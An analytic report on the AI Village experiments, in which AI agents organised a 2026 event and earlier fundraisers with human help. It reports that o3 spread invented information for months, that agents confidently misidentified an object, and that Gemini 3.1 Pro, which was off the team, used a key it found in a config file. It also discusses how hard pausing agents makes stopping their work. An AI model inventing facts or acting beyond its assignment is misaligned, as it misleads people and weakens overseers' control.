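The team was Claude Opus 4.8 from Anthropic, GPT-5.5 from OpenAI, Gemini 3.5 Flash from Google, and Kimi K2.6. In an opening message that AI Digest reproduces in full, Tekofsky gave them a week of Larissa Schiavo's time and $1,000 that Schiavo could spend for them on request. Schiavo would be on call in the group chat from 9 am to 5 pm. She could push back on their plans or suggest alternatives, but Tekofsky described her as "ultimately interested in supporting your aims and interests rather than her own".

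It is unclear whether Sage paid Schiavo. A working week on call is a lot to ask of a volunteer, and Tekofsky introduced her as an experienced event organiser, which suggests she was hired. But she had run the park reading without pay, so she may have volunteered again. It is also unclear whether the $1,000 had to cover hiring the venue.

The 2026 event is less well documented than the reading, which both Schiavo and the staff wrote up. AI Digest's list of its posts, *Interactive AI explainers*, had no recap of the event by late November 2026, and Schiavo doesn't seem to have published one. The remaining sources are the logs and the model-written goal page, whose narrative has errors. For example, it puts a staff announcement about "tonight" at midnight, at the start of the day of the event, but the announcement came at 5:03 pm in San Francisco, less than two hours before the doors opened.

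### A venue in one afternoon

GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" almost immediately, and Opus suggested an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup". The agents merged the two ideas before Schiavo joined the chat. She offered them a choice of The Fold, which holds about 150 people, or Vivarium, which holds about 300. All four agents chose The Fold, and she signed the rental agreement that day. By mid-afternoon the event had a paid-for venue, a time (7 to 10 pm on Saturday) and an invitation page on Partiful.

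The 2025 agents spent around 28 hours of running time looking for a venue and didn't find one. The new team was much faster, mainly because it had far less to do. Schiavo had already narrowed the choice to two places, and she could sign a contract and pay. She probably also opened the Partiful page, since the site had required phone verification when o3 tried it the year before. It is unclear how Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5 would have handled an unanswered email to a library.

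The agents' drafts put the venue on 29th Street instead of 26th Street, a potentially serious mistake that Opus caught before the address went on the flyers.

GPT-5.5 made about 20 additions to the team's shared files that first day. They covered the running order, food, printing, templates for volunteers, a ranking of journalists and a text for the newsletter. Earlier models in the Village had also written too many documents, and the newer ones were evidently still doing so. On Tuesday Schiavo asked the agents to remove the duplication, and they cut the plans down to one authoritative file.

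### Signs, stations and web tools

The agents planned the evening around live demonstrations and hands-on stations for guests. Claude Fable 5, a new Anthropic model, joined the team on Tuesday afternoon and tested all of it. It went through every handout and sign as "Sam", a shy guest with no technical knowledge who won't ask for help.

This turned up several faults. One station could leave a guest stuck with no fallback, and the schedule sign showed old times. According to AI Digest's *Claude Fable 5*, a poster had also lost its QR codes because the software that produced the PDF had silently dropped the images. Fable 5 also complained that the material introduced something called the demo bowl and then never used it, calling it "a Chekhov's gun that's printed but never loaded or fired". The team had fixed the faults in the event material by the end of the day.

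In 2025 nobody noticed the broken branch of *Resonance* until it was in front of the audience, so Fable 5's test of the material four days before the 2026 event is some of the best evidence that the newer agents organise better. It helped that Fable 5 had written none of the material. But it could test only what an agent can read on a screen, and the worst problems on the night involved timing and being able to see the room.

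Fable 5 also built two web tools. Guests could use the Prompt Relay from their phones, and the Artifact Wall showed their haikus, headlines and other short pieces on a projected page. On Wednesday Binksmith gave the agents web hosting with databases, so their pages could store what visitors typed. The agents finished the print files by 5 pm that day, after Fable 5 found two more serious errors in them.

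On Thursday and Friday, Schiavo went to Costco and FedEx, settled the details of the cash bar, and used FedEx again when her home printer broke. She reached The Fold at 1:19 pm on Friday and tested the slides, Wi-Fi, microphones, projector, QR codes and both web tools, and everything worked.

The division of labour, as far as AI Digest's pages show it, was roughly this:

| Part of the event | The agents | Schiavo and other people |
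|---|---|---|
| Concept | Merged two of their own ideas | No recorded part |
| Venue | Chose The Fold | Schiavo offered two venues and signed the rental |
| Publicity | Wrote a newsletter text | The staff sent out the newsletter |
| Print | Designed and corrected the files, priced the order | Schiavo made header images and got the printing done |
| Web tools | Built the relay and the wall | Schiavo suggested the wall and tested both; Binksmith supplied hosting |
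| Food and drink | Drew up plans | Schiavo shopped and dealt with the bar |
| The evening | Wrote instructions, spoke, answered questions | Schiavo ran the show with help from friends |

Schiavo used her right to push back at least once, when the agents decided not to put QR codes on anything printed. They reversed the decision within the hour. She was probably right, since guests needed an easy way to open the web tools on their phones.

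The agents don't appear to have turned down any of her suggestions, although a summary could easily leave out small refusals. They were formally in charge and she was there to support them, but they seem to have deferred to her whenever she had a view, much as the 2025 agents took up Binksmith's hint about choosing a goal. That was sensible, because she knew the city and was the only person on the team who had run events before. But it means that "the agents decided" is often another way of saying that they agreed with her.

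### Missed cues

The staff ran a special session on Saturday evening. Anthropic had suspended access to Fable 5, so the original four agents carried on without it. Schiavo's friends Aimee and Noah came to help with the demonstrations and games, and Opus wrote them a one-page guide within minutes of her asking. Gemini then announced the same guide. The agents duplicated each other's work like this several times that day.

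At 7:14 pm Schiavo asked the agents to put instructions for running the show at the top of her to-do list. Opus added them, with two cues for her to post in a chat room that Binksmith had set up for the performance. This was an improvement on 2025, when the guide never arrived.

The show started badly. At 7:30 Schiavo cued Opus to open a four-line welcome, one line per agent. Opus took 69 seconds to respond, and GPT-5.5 had to remind it. The agents then posted their lines as ordinary chat messages, which nobody in the room could hear. Binksmith had given them a text-to-speech command that week, and Opus had tested it on Tuesday, but a helper called george had to remind them to use it. They then repeated the lines aloud. Schiavo called Kimi's name twice before it delivered the fourth.

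At 7:48 she started the second demonstration, in which each agent was supposed to say who it was excited to see at the event. GPT-5.5 answered before Opus could explain the order. Kimi was silent again when its turn came. Schiavo typed "kimi", asked whether it was up, and then suggested that the others improvise. Opus told the guests that Kimi's answer would stay "a happy mystery" and ended the demonstration.

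The main cause was the pause after every 40 actions, when an agent consolidates its memory and can't answer messages. Binksmith explains that the agent must also rewrite its notes if they have grown too long, which presumably lengthens the pause. On an ordinary day the pause hardly matters, because the other agents' messages can wait a minute, but Opus was consolidating its memory when its first cue came.

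Kimi later gave a similar explanation for its silence in the second demonstration, saying it had consolidated "with stale memory" and missed its cue. Its new session presumably began with notes about an earlier point in the show, so it didn't know its turn had come even once it was free to speak. Nobody has explained why it was slow in the welcome.

Such interruptions were almost certain over a whole evening. Fable 5 has averaged 78 computer actions an hour, according to AI Digest. At that rate, each of the four agents would reach 40 actions about every half hour, or about six times in a three-hour event. Their rehearsal on Thursday had gone perfectly, but it lasted under two and a half minutes and could easily have fallen between two consolidations.

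Kimi proposed that agents never consolidate during a live slot and that they check the chat every 15 seconds. The first proposal makes sense, since the server encourages consolidation without forcing it, and all four agents could have written their notes just before the doors opened. The second might backfire because, if each check counts as an action, an agent would use up its 40 actions in ten minutes and be prompted to consolidate three times as often. It seems better to have whoever opened the item close it if one agent is silent for about 30 seconds, as the agents' reviews also suggested.

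The Village's software also hindered the agents. It automatically prompts agents that keep pausing, and it did this to GPT-5.5 and Opus during the welcome. This keeps agents busy on a normal weekday, but it suits a live performance poorly because performers have to wait for their cues.

### The coat hanger

A guest called Toshi told the agents that the evening felt like a "generic AI creativity lab". Opus replied that much of what felt safe about it was "scar tissue". It said the agents couldn't see the room and had been afraid of failing in front of real people, so they had designed everything with paper versions and fallbacks. It called this "agents over-optimizing to not embarrass ourselves".

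AI Digest's page treats this as the best moment of the night. It was a good answer, and the agents had prepared a lot of fallbacks, including a backup script that GPT-5.5 promised not to run unless somebody asked. But it doesn't explain much, because the agents had settled on the concept in the first minutes of Monday, before they planned any fallbacks, by combining the first two ideas that came up. "Showcase & Meetup" would fit almost any gathering about AI, whereas *Resonance*, whatever its faults as fiction, had given the 2025 audience a particular story to argue over. Opus was also answering a critic in front of an audience, and a model will readily produce a charming confession in that situation, whether or not anything like fear influenced the planning.

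Toshi then held a coat hanger up to the camera. Gemini identified it as a utility knife, GPT-5.5 described it as cloth or a strap, and Opus described a blank white rectangle.

The agents had a very limited view of the room, which one later compared to a keyhole. AI Digest doesn't describe the video link, but agents in the Village see their screens only as still pictures, so each was probably judging from a single frame. A thin object that somebody is waving may well be blurred or partly out of shot in any one frame. These models would most likely recognise a coat hanger in a clear photograph, and their three very different answers also suggest that they had different pictures, or one too poor to identify the object.

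Their confidence is harder to excuse, because an agent with a bad picture could have said so and asked Toshi to hold the object still, and apparently none did. Opus's answer is slightly easier to defend than the others, since a blank white rectangle may be an accurate description of what was on its screen. As with the inventions of 2025, the agents filled a gap in what they knew with something plausible, but this time everyone in the room could see the right answer, so the mistake was funny and did no harm.

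The humans made a mistake too, on the cake from Timeless Bakery, which read "AI Village Feild Day". Opus said both species had now embarrassed themselves.

The hands-on part of the evening went better. Guests posted 13 pieces to the Artifact Wall, starting at 7:58 pm. One was a report about a program that rated every message from its developers as "dangerously sarcastic", and another was a plan for a banquet of Dead Sea oceanographers at a dim sum restaurant. Some guests posted more than once, so fewer than 13 people may have taken part, but that is still a good response from a room of 15 guests. The web tools suited the agents because the agents had built and tested them beforehand and nobody had to wait for an agent to speak.

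### Fifteen guests from more than seventy sign-ups

More than 70 people signed up on Partiful, and 15 came, about one in five. AI Digest counted 23 people at the earlier park reading.

The agents, or at least the team around them, attracted far more interest in 2026. AI Digest records only eight sign-ups two days before the 2025 park reading. In 2026 there were 37 by Tuesday, the morning after the newsletter went out, and more than 50 by the end of that day. The two counts aren't directly comparable. The newsletter has readers in many places, and saying yes on Partiful takes a few seconds, so some of the 70 probably lived in other cities and signed up only to show support. In 2025 many guests were friends of Schiavo's who may never have used the form. There is no record of how many of the 15 she knew.

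The timing may have mattered too. The 2026 agents gave people five days' notice for an event on a Saturday night, when many people have other plans, while the 2025 agents gave eight days' notice for a Wednesday evening in a park. The event was also less novel, since many of Schiavo's friends had already been to one.

Even without these differences, the gap could be due to chance. If two equally attractive events drew 38 guests between them, their attendance would differ by eight or more about one time in four. In practice, a gap that large would be more common, because friends tend to come or stay home together.

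So the lower count is poor evidence of worse organising. The agents' work in the week before was plainly better than in 2025: the address was right, the sign-up page worked, somebody had tested the handouts, and Schiavo had her instructions. They also did it in less time, with 36 hours of running time on the timeline against 48. (The 36 is probably only approximate, since Binksmith gives the normal hours as 10 am to 2 pm and the agents worked until about 5 pm on at least two days that week.)

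It is less clear how much of the improvement came from the models. Schiavo and the $1,000 budget removed the obstacles that the 2025 team could not overcome, which were finding a room, paying for it and having someone on site. If she spent the whole budget, the event cost at least $67 a guest. A fairer test would give the 2025 models the same organiser and money, or give the 2026 models neither.

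### Park clean-ups, and events since June

The Village had come close to the second of those tests four months earlier. For five days from 9 February 2026, the agents' goal was to adopt a park and get it cleaned, with no organiser assigned. According to AI Digest's *Adopt a park and get it cleaned!*, the agents used public complaints data to pick Devoe Park in the Bronx, which had 260 litter complaints, and Mission Dolores Park in San Francisco.

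They ran into much the same trouble as the 2025 team. They struggled for hours with a Google Form for volunteers and couldn't work out which of them owned it. Nobody replied to their formal requests for human helpers. San Francisco's parks department said it needed three to four weeks' notice, so they postponed that clean-up. On the fourth day Gemini 3 Pro discovered that all their material for Devoe Park gave the address of a different park three miles away. In June Opus caught the equivalent mistake on the first day.

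Even so, 13 people signed up, ten for Devoe Park and three for San Francisco. Much of the credit belongs to a volunteer called Alice, who wrote as bearsharktopus-dev. She found the project online, promoted it on Tumblr and said she would bring a group of four to the Bronx. She also cleaned a park in Philadelphia on her own initiative and sent the agents a report with before-and-after photographs. One of the San Francisco volunteers said the agents' article on why parks stay dirty had caught their attention, which is rare direct evidence that the agents' own writing recruited somebody.

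The main clean-up was scheduled for noon on Saturday 14 February, but AI Digest's page ends the day before. Binksmith later listed organising a park clean-up among the agents' goals but didn't say how many of the ten turned up, if any.

The agents don't seem to have organised another in-person event between June and late November 2026. The only possible exception in AI Digest's posts is a "Swarmchasing Hackathon", whose winners AI Digest announced, but there is no sign that the agents organised it or that anyone met in person.

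## Which work was done by people

People helped at almost every stage of the four efforts. Some of this help was essential, and some made no difference to the outcome. A director who tells the agents to stop looking for a venue has done part of the organising, while a runner who gives away spare pizza has helped without doing any of it.

### Five kinds of help

A person could do five things for the agents:

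1. Do a task that the agents could not do. Schiavo read *Resonance* aloud in 2025 and signed the rental agreement in 2026.
2. Change the plan, as Binksmith did when he told the agents to use a park.
3. Correct a false belief, such as the belief in a list of 93 contacts.
4. Supply resources, meaning money, equipment, accounts or an audience.
5. Be the donor or guest whose response was the goal.

Some acts are hard to classify. When visitors taught the agents to paste a link with Ctrl-V, this was probably a very small change of plan, since the visitors didn't do the task for them or correct a false belief. Other acts fit two categories. When Binksmith told the 2026 agents the real fundraising record, he corrected a false belief and gave them a new target.

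People's changes to the agents' plans and corrections of their mistakes count most against the agents' independence, because an organiser is supposed to decide what to do and to know whether the guest list exists. Tasks that people did for the agents count for less, since human organisers also leave much of the physical work, such as catering, to others. Donors and guests hardly count at all, because every fundraiser needs donors, although it matters who recruited them.

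### Who did what

The table covers all four efforts. "Strangers" are people with no known earlier involvement in the Village. Schiavo is listed as a volunteer in both years, although the staff assigned her to the agents in 2026 and may have paid her.

| Task | Agents | Volunteers and chat visitors | Staff | Strangers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Donation page | Set up two in 2025 and one in 2026 | Unclear whether anyone helped with sign-up checks | Unclear, as for visitors | No known part |
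| Publicity | Wrote nearly all of it | Suggested a profile picture (2025), a YouTube channel and a game (2026) | Sent out the newsletter for the 2026 event; restricted outreach (2026) | Unclear how many passed it on |
| Venue | Searched for a room, then chose which park (2025); picked one of two halls (2026) | A visitor found the library's online booking (2025); Schiavo offered the halls and signed (2026) | Told the agents to use a park (2025); unclear whether their $1,000 covered the hall (2026) | Venues set conditions or quoted prices (2025) |
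| Guest list | Made the 2025 forms; unclear who opened the 2026 invitation page | Explained how to share links; Schiavo's friends came (2025) | Ended the search for the 93 contacts (2025) | Signed up and came; unclear how many |
| Facilitator | Found three willing people (2025) | Schiavo in both years; Aimee and Noah helped (2026) | Assigned Schiavo (2026) | Two people from the sign-up form agreed (2025) |
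| Livestream | Shared the link (2025) | A friend of the developers filmed (2025); unclear who did in 2026 | Found the person filming (2025) | No known part |
| Story (2025) | Wrote it and made the slides | Urged GPT-4.1 to get on with it; read it aloud | Hinted that a story alone was too modest | Unclear who on Twitter suggested an event |
| Repairs | Rewrote the broken slide (2025); corrected signs and web pages (2026) | Reported many of the faults | Restored logins; fixed the outreach tool (2026) | Unclear who reported the broken sign-up form (2025) |
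| Purchases | None | Schiavo offered to buy a cake (2025) and did the shopping (2026) | Supplied the budget (2026) | Runners gave away pizza (2025) |

The agents did nearly all the writing and web work, while people did the tasks that required physical presence, a signature or money. This division hardly changed between 2025 and 2026, and better models would not have changed it much.

In 2025, the agents mostly fixed faults after a person had pointed them out, but by 2026 they were finding many themselves. Half an hour before the doors opened at the 2026 event, Opus noticed two spam messages on the Artifact Wall. Gemini 3.5 Flash was supposed to clear the wall but had paused. According to AI Digest, Gemini 3.1 Pro read about the problem from the other chat room and hid the messages. A year earlier, a visitor would probably have had to point out the problem and explain it several times.

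The staff also steered the 2026 fundraiser more than its closed chat suggests. When Tekofsky fixed the outreach tool on 15 April, she urged the agents to "apply all your creativity" and do more than post links. AI Digest's *Choose a charity and raise as much money as you can for it* (2026) presents the games and videos as the result of her urging. One of the fundraising models wrote that summary, however, and the agents may have made some of the games and videos anyway.

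### Taking the person away

One way to judge how much a person mattered to a result is to ask whether it would still have happened if they had done nothing and everything else had stayed the same. Nobody can repeat the events of June 2025 to check, so the answers are guesses, though some have much better support than others.

The event on 18 June would almost certainly not have happened without the instruction to use a park. After nearly four weeks of searching, the agents had neither a room nor any money. They might eventually have thought of a park, but they would then probably have applied for a permit and got stuck at that step, as they did with their second gathering and as newer agents did with the San Francisco clean-up. A visitor could have suggested using a park without a permit, but there is no record of one doing so in those four weeks, and the agents might not have listened.

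The correction about the contact list probably mattered less. By 13 June the agents already had a park and a date, and neither depended on the list. Without Binksmith's message they would probably have kept searching, because visitors had already told them the same thing to no effect. That could have used up the two ordinary sessions left before the event day. But people were signing up on the form anyway, and a single tweet was enough to find Schiavo. Most likely the reading would still have happened with fewer guests, though there was some risk that it wouldn't have happened at all. The source of the trouble was o3. Tekofsky writes that the staff later removed it from the Village after it had spent months spreading invented information.

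Schiavo writes that the phrase "PRIMARY HOPE" flattered her, and that noticing this reminded her how "replaceable" she was. She probably was replaceable as a reader of the story, since two people from the sign-up form had already said yes to Opus. If each had a one-in-five chance of coming, about the turnout rate among people who signed up in 2026, there was a 36% chance that at least one would come. If each had an even chance, it was 75%. The person filming was also in the park by 6:30 and could presumably have read from the slides if nobody else came.

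A replacement for Schiavo might not have brought a satellite dish. Without a connection, nobody could have told the agents about the broken branch, and there might have been no stream. Most of the guests were people Schiavo knew, so the audience could easily have been a dozen or fewer. Still, the agents could have held a reading with a different facilitator. They had found all three candidates themselves, which is some of the better evidence of their organising ability.

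In 2026 Schiavo was much harder to replace, because the hall and the spending depended on her. The agents had no second candidate and had not needed to look for one. Without her, they would probably have had much the same trouble as the agents who planned the park clean-up.

The 2025 reading would have gone ahead without the livestreamer. The guests would still have voted, and Schiavo could have typed the results into the chat, which the agents were already reading. People outside San Francisco would have missed it, and there would be less evidence of what happened. But the agents' goal was to gather people in person, so viewers on Twitch didn't count towards it. It is unknown whether the agents could have found somebody to film, because the staff didn't ask them to try.

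The donors are the hardest case to classify. Most of the $1,984 came from people who were watching the Village. A school fundraiser depends on parents in a similar way, but parents come with the school, whereas the agents' audience came largely through AI Digest. In its funding application, AI Digest reported about 15,000 newsletter subscribers and a Twitter following that had grown from about 800 to about 3,800 in the two and a half months to 5 June 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's own account had 177 followers three weeks into the campaign. The donations were the response the agents wanted, but staff largely supplied the audience that the donors came from. The agents helped to attract that audience by being fun to watch, which is useful to a charity but not quite the same as being good at fundraising.

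When AI Digest closed the chat to visitors, it came fairly close to testing what the agents could do without any of them. According to Tekofsky, the agents later recruited 39 participants for their own experiment, and one agent gained 98 subscribers for its Substack newsletter. She calls such achievements "almost fully autonomous", but adds that the Village's viewers often served as the audience and customers. So the agents could do without visitors' advice, at least once newer models had joined, but nobody has tested whether they could do without the audience as well.

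### Measuring help by counting it

Researchers who test agents have started to measure human help, mostly by counting it. *CowPilot* (2025) describes a system in which a person and an agent take turns on the same web task. It counts the steps each takes and how often the person pauses the agent to take over. *HAS-Bench* (2026), a set of tests for humans and agents working together, measures how involved people were by their share of all steps. A higher share doesn't necessarily mean a better result.

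*Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of such measures, gives two formulas for how often a supervisor has to step in. One averages a score across runs, presumably 1 if somebody stepped in and 0 if nobody did. The other divides the total number of interventions by the total number of steps.

These formulas give very different results for the Village. Staff or their assigned organiser stepped in during all four efforts, so the rate per run is 100%. The rate per step would be tiny. Four agents would have taken about 14,000 to 29,000 actions in the 48 hours they spent on the 2025 event, if each worked at the 75 to 149 computer actions an hour that AI Digest has logged for early agents. The instruction to use a park was one message, equal to less than 0.01% of that total. *CowPilot*'s count of interventions would exclude it, because Binksmith didn't take over an agent's computer.

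The "rescue rate" in *HAS-Bench* is a better measure for this purpose. It is the share of tasks that agents fail alone but complete when a person takes part, which is close to an experimental test of removing the person. To calculate it, AI Digest would have to give the same models the same goal with and without human help, which it doesn't seem to have done for either the fundraiser or the event.

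*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) proposes something similar called assisted evaluation, which finds the least user involvement an agent needs to pass a given threshold. If the threshold for the park reading is that a few people hear the story in public, the minimum was probably one message from the staff, one person to read, and the guests. Many more people joined in, which suggests that a lot of the help in the chat was unnecessary.

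They also treat autonomy as the developer's choice, separate from the agent's capability, and sort agents by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver or observer. By this standard, the 2026 agents had less autonomy than their predecessors in one respect, because staff had to approve any message to a stranger. Tekofsky nevertheless writes that the closed chat shows the agents' "fully autonomous capabilities". She is referring to the lack of outside advice in the chat, not to what the agents were allowed to do.

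The framework also fits the Village less well because it defines the user as whoever makes the initial request. In all four efforts, the staff made that request. Most of the people who helped the agents were visitors, volunteers and donors, so the definition excludes them.

Whether an intervention spoils a test also depends on what the test is for. In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026), including Tekofsky, discuss long, messy tasks in real settings, with the AI Village among their examples. They let people clear obstacles incidental to the ability being tested, because otherwise a robot check could end the run before anyone learned much. In their own trial, an agent built a simple iPhone app and got it into Apple's App Store. It needed one avoidable intervention, after it forgot where it had stored some credentials.

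By this standard, a visitor who coaches an agent through a robot check does little harm to a test of event planning. The instruction to use a park does much more harm, because finding a venue was a large part of the planning. The offer to phone the library falls in between. The agents couldn't speak on the phone, but a good planner with that limitation would have looked for an online booking form before anyone had to point it out.

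### How visible the help was

Kapoor and colleagues recommend that experimenters document every intervention, since undocumented help can make agents look more autonomous than they were. AI Digest does this fairly well. In its recap of the park reading, it describes the agents as running "(mostly) autonomously" and reports the instruction about the park, the livestreamer and the offer to phone the library. The staff's messages are in the public chat logs. Binksmith estimates that in 2026 the staff typically sent one message to start a goal and perhaps one to four more over a 20-hour week to steer it.

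Titles and short summaries tend to leave out the help people gave. The recap is titled "AI Organizes Event" on AI Digest's site and *The Story of the World's First AI-Organized Event* in AI Village's newsletter, though the text of both versions is nearly identical and describes the help. The Cognitive Revolution's description of its interview with Binksmith credits the agents with raising $2,000 and organising an event for 23 people, but doesn't mention the visitors' or staff's part in either. Binksmith talks about both in the interview itself.

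On the pages for the two 2026 efforts, AI Digest's staff write under the opening message that the agents have since "been working almost entirely autonomously". This is reasonable for the fundraiser but misleading for the AI Digest event, where the opening message gives the agents an experienced organiser for a week. The line looks like standard text that nobody adjusted.

Although Kapoor and colleagues recommend documenting interventions, their table comparing ten such experiments describes the human role in the AI Village as "Setup-only". This seems to be a simplification. It is roughly right for many of the goals after the chat closed, but wrong for spring 2025.

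None of this looks like an attempt to hide anything. Tekofsky's review of 2025 was more careful than the earlier recap, crediting the first two results to agents "with active human participation in chat". But some of the help would be hard to reconstruct even from the logs, because the chat might not show every help desk answer or every time a staff member logged an agent back in. The recaps also give no total for this help.

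### Was the reading "AI-organised"?

The case for the label is that organising is mostly getting other people to do things. The agents wrote the story and made the slides, the sign-up form and a website. They chose the park and the date, recruited the facilitator, advertised the event, and sent a survey afterwards. Schiavo treated them as the organisers and asked their permission to start five minutes late. If a human had done all this, nobody would credit the reader or the guests with organising the event.

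The argument against calling the agents the organisers is that people made some of the decisions that define an organiser's job, and a human who needed this much direction would be closer to an assistant. A Twitter user suggested an event, and the staff encouraged the idea. Binksmith decided to hold it in a park without a permit, and the staff arranged the filming. Schiavo worked out how to get online and be heard, without anyone asking her to, and probably brought in much of the audience.

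The objections about direction are stronger than the ones about labour. The agents could not settle on a place until their supervisor told them what sort of place to choose, which matters much more than a person having to read the slides. "Organised by AI agents under staff direction" would be more accurate.

An outside journalist applied a stricter standard to a similar event. In March 2026 an AI agent called Gaskell emailed a Guardian writer to offer a story about a meetup it was organising in Manchester. *The rapid rise of social gatherings conceived and enacted by LLMs* (Carrigan, 2026) quotes the writer's conclusion that the agent was not "independently capable of throwing a party". Both the 2025 and 2026 Village agents would have failed that standard too, since even the 2026 agents had Schiavo's help from the first day.

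The event may not have been the first organized by an AI. NYU ITP, an arts and technology programme at New York University, describes a performance at a party in which the artist acted as "human interface" for an AI. This may be an earlier example, depending on how much of the party the AI arranged. In her review, Tekofsky writes "probably the first ever AI-organized event", which is about as strong a claim as the evidence supports.

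A label of this kind fits the 2025 fundraiser better than it fits the reading. The agents picked a charity and had a donation page up on the first day, as far as anyone knows without the staff changing their plan. Staff and visitors later saved them some time, but donors could have used the page without that help. The main doubts are whether somebody helped with the sign-up checks and how much credit the agents deserve for an audience that came with the project.

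### Becker's two reservations

The Village's tiny sample and Joel Becker's doubts about its set-up both limit what anyone can learn from it. His doubts included the "elicitation", which means getting a model to perform as well as it can. He still thought the project deserved more money as science, and complained that other funders, and perhaps the staff, saw it mainly as communications. In a later comment on the AI Digest application, he called the project one of the most interesting scientific bets in AI. He reasoned that models were close to the top scores on many difficult technical tests but could not carry out basic experiments, so somebody should find out why.

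The staff have since looked into the first doubt. Binksmith reports that they added a second copy of Claude Opus 4.5, running in software based on Claude Code, Anthropic's tool for programmers, and noticed no major difference between the copies over four months. This is somewhat reassuring, but it rests on the staff's impressions of one model, released months after the 2025 efforts. It is little evidence of whether o1 could have sent its press release with better tools. Tekofsky concedes that an agent able to send email through a direct software connection might still struggle with Gmail's buttons.

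Help from visitors and staff made the 2025 agents look more capable than they were, while awkward software made them look less capable, and nobody knows which effect was larger.

There have been two fundraisers and two in-person events, each with different models and conditions. Kapoor and colleagues accept small samples in exchange for realistic tests, which they think can show what an agent is able to do but cannot rank agents reliably. That defence is weaker for the 2025 reading, because the four agents had a director, a volunteer and a chat full of advisers, so the event shows only what the agents and people could do together.

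Tekofsky calls the Village "a field experiment" rather than a lab experiment that would allow neat conclusions. Social scientists usually reserve that term for studies that deliberately give different groups different conditions in a real setting, often at random. AI Digest didn't do this in the four efforts. Her other comparison, to an anthropologist visiting a village, seems closer, though anthropologists don't normally tell the people they study where to hold an event.

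Becker thought that the Village "currently isn't doing a great job at science but has a tonne of potential". Some of that potential is probably in the chat logs. A researcher could sort the human messages from spring 2025 into the five kinds of help and check which ones the agents acted on. There was only one park reading, but the messages would provide many separate cases in which a person told an agent something useful.

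## What continued while agents were paused or withdrawn

Schiavo answered Claude 3.7 Sonnet at 1:25 pm on 17 June 2025, about 25 minutes after the agents' session would normally have ended. She didn't realise that the agents were offline and couldn't read her messages. She offered to help, asked whether they could have a call, and requested the guides. Half an hour later she wrote that she was "very flexible, just let me know when". At 2:36 pm she wrote that she would be in the park at 6:30 the next day and was only waiting for the guide.

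The agents stayed off for roughly 29 hours, until 6 pm on 18 June. In the meantime, Schiavo decided to attend without a confirmation, because Sonnet's one email had given her a place, a time and a job. The agents couldn't plan during the pause, but the event still went ahead because people had most of the remaining work to do.

Pausing the agents did little to stop a project that was already under way. Their web pages and the agreements people had made also mostly remained in place, as did one agent's work after its maker withdrew the model.

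### Pages that stayed open

A donation page can take donations while no agents are running. The agents don't run at weekends, but the second fundraiser's total rose from $235 on Friday 10 April 2026 to $300 by the following Tuesday. In between, gemini-3-1-pro celebrated a total of $280 in a post. The agent later rewrote the text, but the post's web address still contains the original title, about a surprise weekend donation.

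People also kept using the sign-up pages when no agent was watching. In 2025, Claude Opus 4 found that eight people had filled in the form without any agent noticing. In 2026, according to AI Digest, the staff's newsletter brought in more sign-ups overnight, while the agents were off.

Some of these pages also outlasted the campaigns. JustGiving marks the 2025 malaria page as closed, but Claude Sonnet's page, *Claude's fundraiser for Helen Keller International*, has no such notice and still has a prompt to share the appeal. In their final EA Forum post, *Last Chance to Make a Difference!*, the agents linked to both pages and wrote that the campaign "ends today, May 9th". In 2026 GPT-5.4 marked the campaign as over on the agents' own website, but Claude Opus 46 Model's donation page kept its Donate button.

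The old fundraising pages don't seem to have raised anything more. The Helen Keller total is still $1,481, as the agents reported on the last day, and the malaria page and the 2026 page each show slightly less than the agents' final count. A page that collects money over a weekend of publicity apparently raises very little afterward, even if it stays open.

To stop this part of a project, someone would have to close every page on the site that hosts it. The staff controlled the agents' Google accounts, so they could probably have reset most of the other passwords by email. Finding all the pages might have been harder, since the agents had made several sign-up forms and had opened or tried to open accounts on many sites. Closing a donation page would not have reversed earlier gifts, which had already gone to the charities.

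### Promises and contracts

People who had agreed to do something generally went on to do it. Schiavo writes that she takes her word very seriously and tries hard to do what she has said she will. This made her a good facilitator, but it also meant that silence from the agents was unlikely to stop her, though three unanswered emails might have kept a less reliable volunteer at home.

She had offered a cake for the second gathering in the park. She described herself as "in a holding pattern" because she didn't know what the agents would want. The staff gave the agents a new goal three days before the picnic, but her offer still stood.

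A supporter had offered cryptocurrency to the 2025 malaria appeal, but it probably never reached the JustGiving page, since the page's final total is no higher than the agents' last count. The agents had no further session on the fundraiser to follow up on the offer.

Cancelling the 2026 event would have meant ending the rental of The Fold, possibly at a cost, and writing to more than 70 people on Partiful. Schiavo had signed the rental agreement and was in daily contact with the agents and staff, so one phone call to her would have started most of this. The park reading was much smaller but in some ways harder to cancel, because there was no venue to turn people away and anyone who had seen the agents' tweets might have come without signing up.

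### Claude Fable 5 leaves before the event

Claude Fable 5 worked on the 2026 event for only a few days before Anthropic withdrew the model. On the afternoon of Friday 12 June, after Schiavo had tested the equipment at the venue, the agent reported that "the full chain phone → relay → wall → database works in the actual room". It had built two links in that chain, the Prompt Relay for guests' phones and the projected Artifact Wall.

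Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) gives the time of the order as 5:21 pm in Washington (2:21 pm in San Francisco) that Friday, the day before the event. AI Digest's page lists the news under the event day because the staff didn't tell the other agents until then.

According to Anthropic, a US government directive issued under export control powers barred only foreign nationals, wherever they were, from using Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5. Anthropic then disabled both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a law firm's guide for clients, describes the same sequence. So the staff correctly told the agents that Anthropic had suspended all access because of the directive.

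This had nothing to do with the Village. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way around the model's safeguards, and thought the order was a misunderstanding. The order did not affect Anthropic's other models, so Claude Opus 4.8 could stay on the event team.

The relay and the wall ran on web hosting and did not need Fable 5, so guests could still use them on Saturday night. Of the remaining agents, Opus 4.8 took responsibility for bugs in both tools and Gemini 3.5 Flash for clearing test entries off the wall. During the evening, guests heard that Fable 5 had done much of the building and that "part of tonight is also us carrying its work forward".

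The other agents could take over because they had the code and the keys. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the wall's moderation key in its memory, and Gemini 3.1 Pro found the key in a configuration file when it stepped in to hide the spam. Gemini 3.1 Pro wasn't on the event team, so pausing the whole team would not have stopped it from stepping in.

To end work of this kind, the staff would have had to pause every agent with access or tell them all to stop. To remove the tools too, they would also have had to take them off the hosting service and withdraw the agents' permission to put them back. An ordinary overnight pause is simpler because it stops all the agents at once, but their pages stay online and their volunteers are still on the way to the park.

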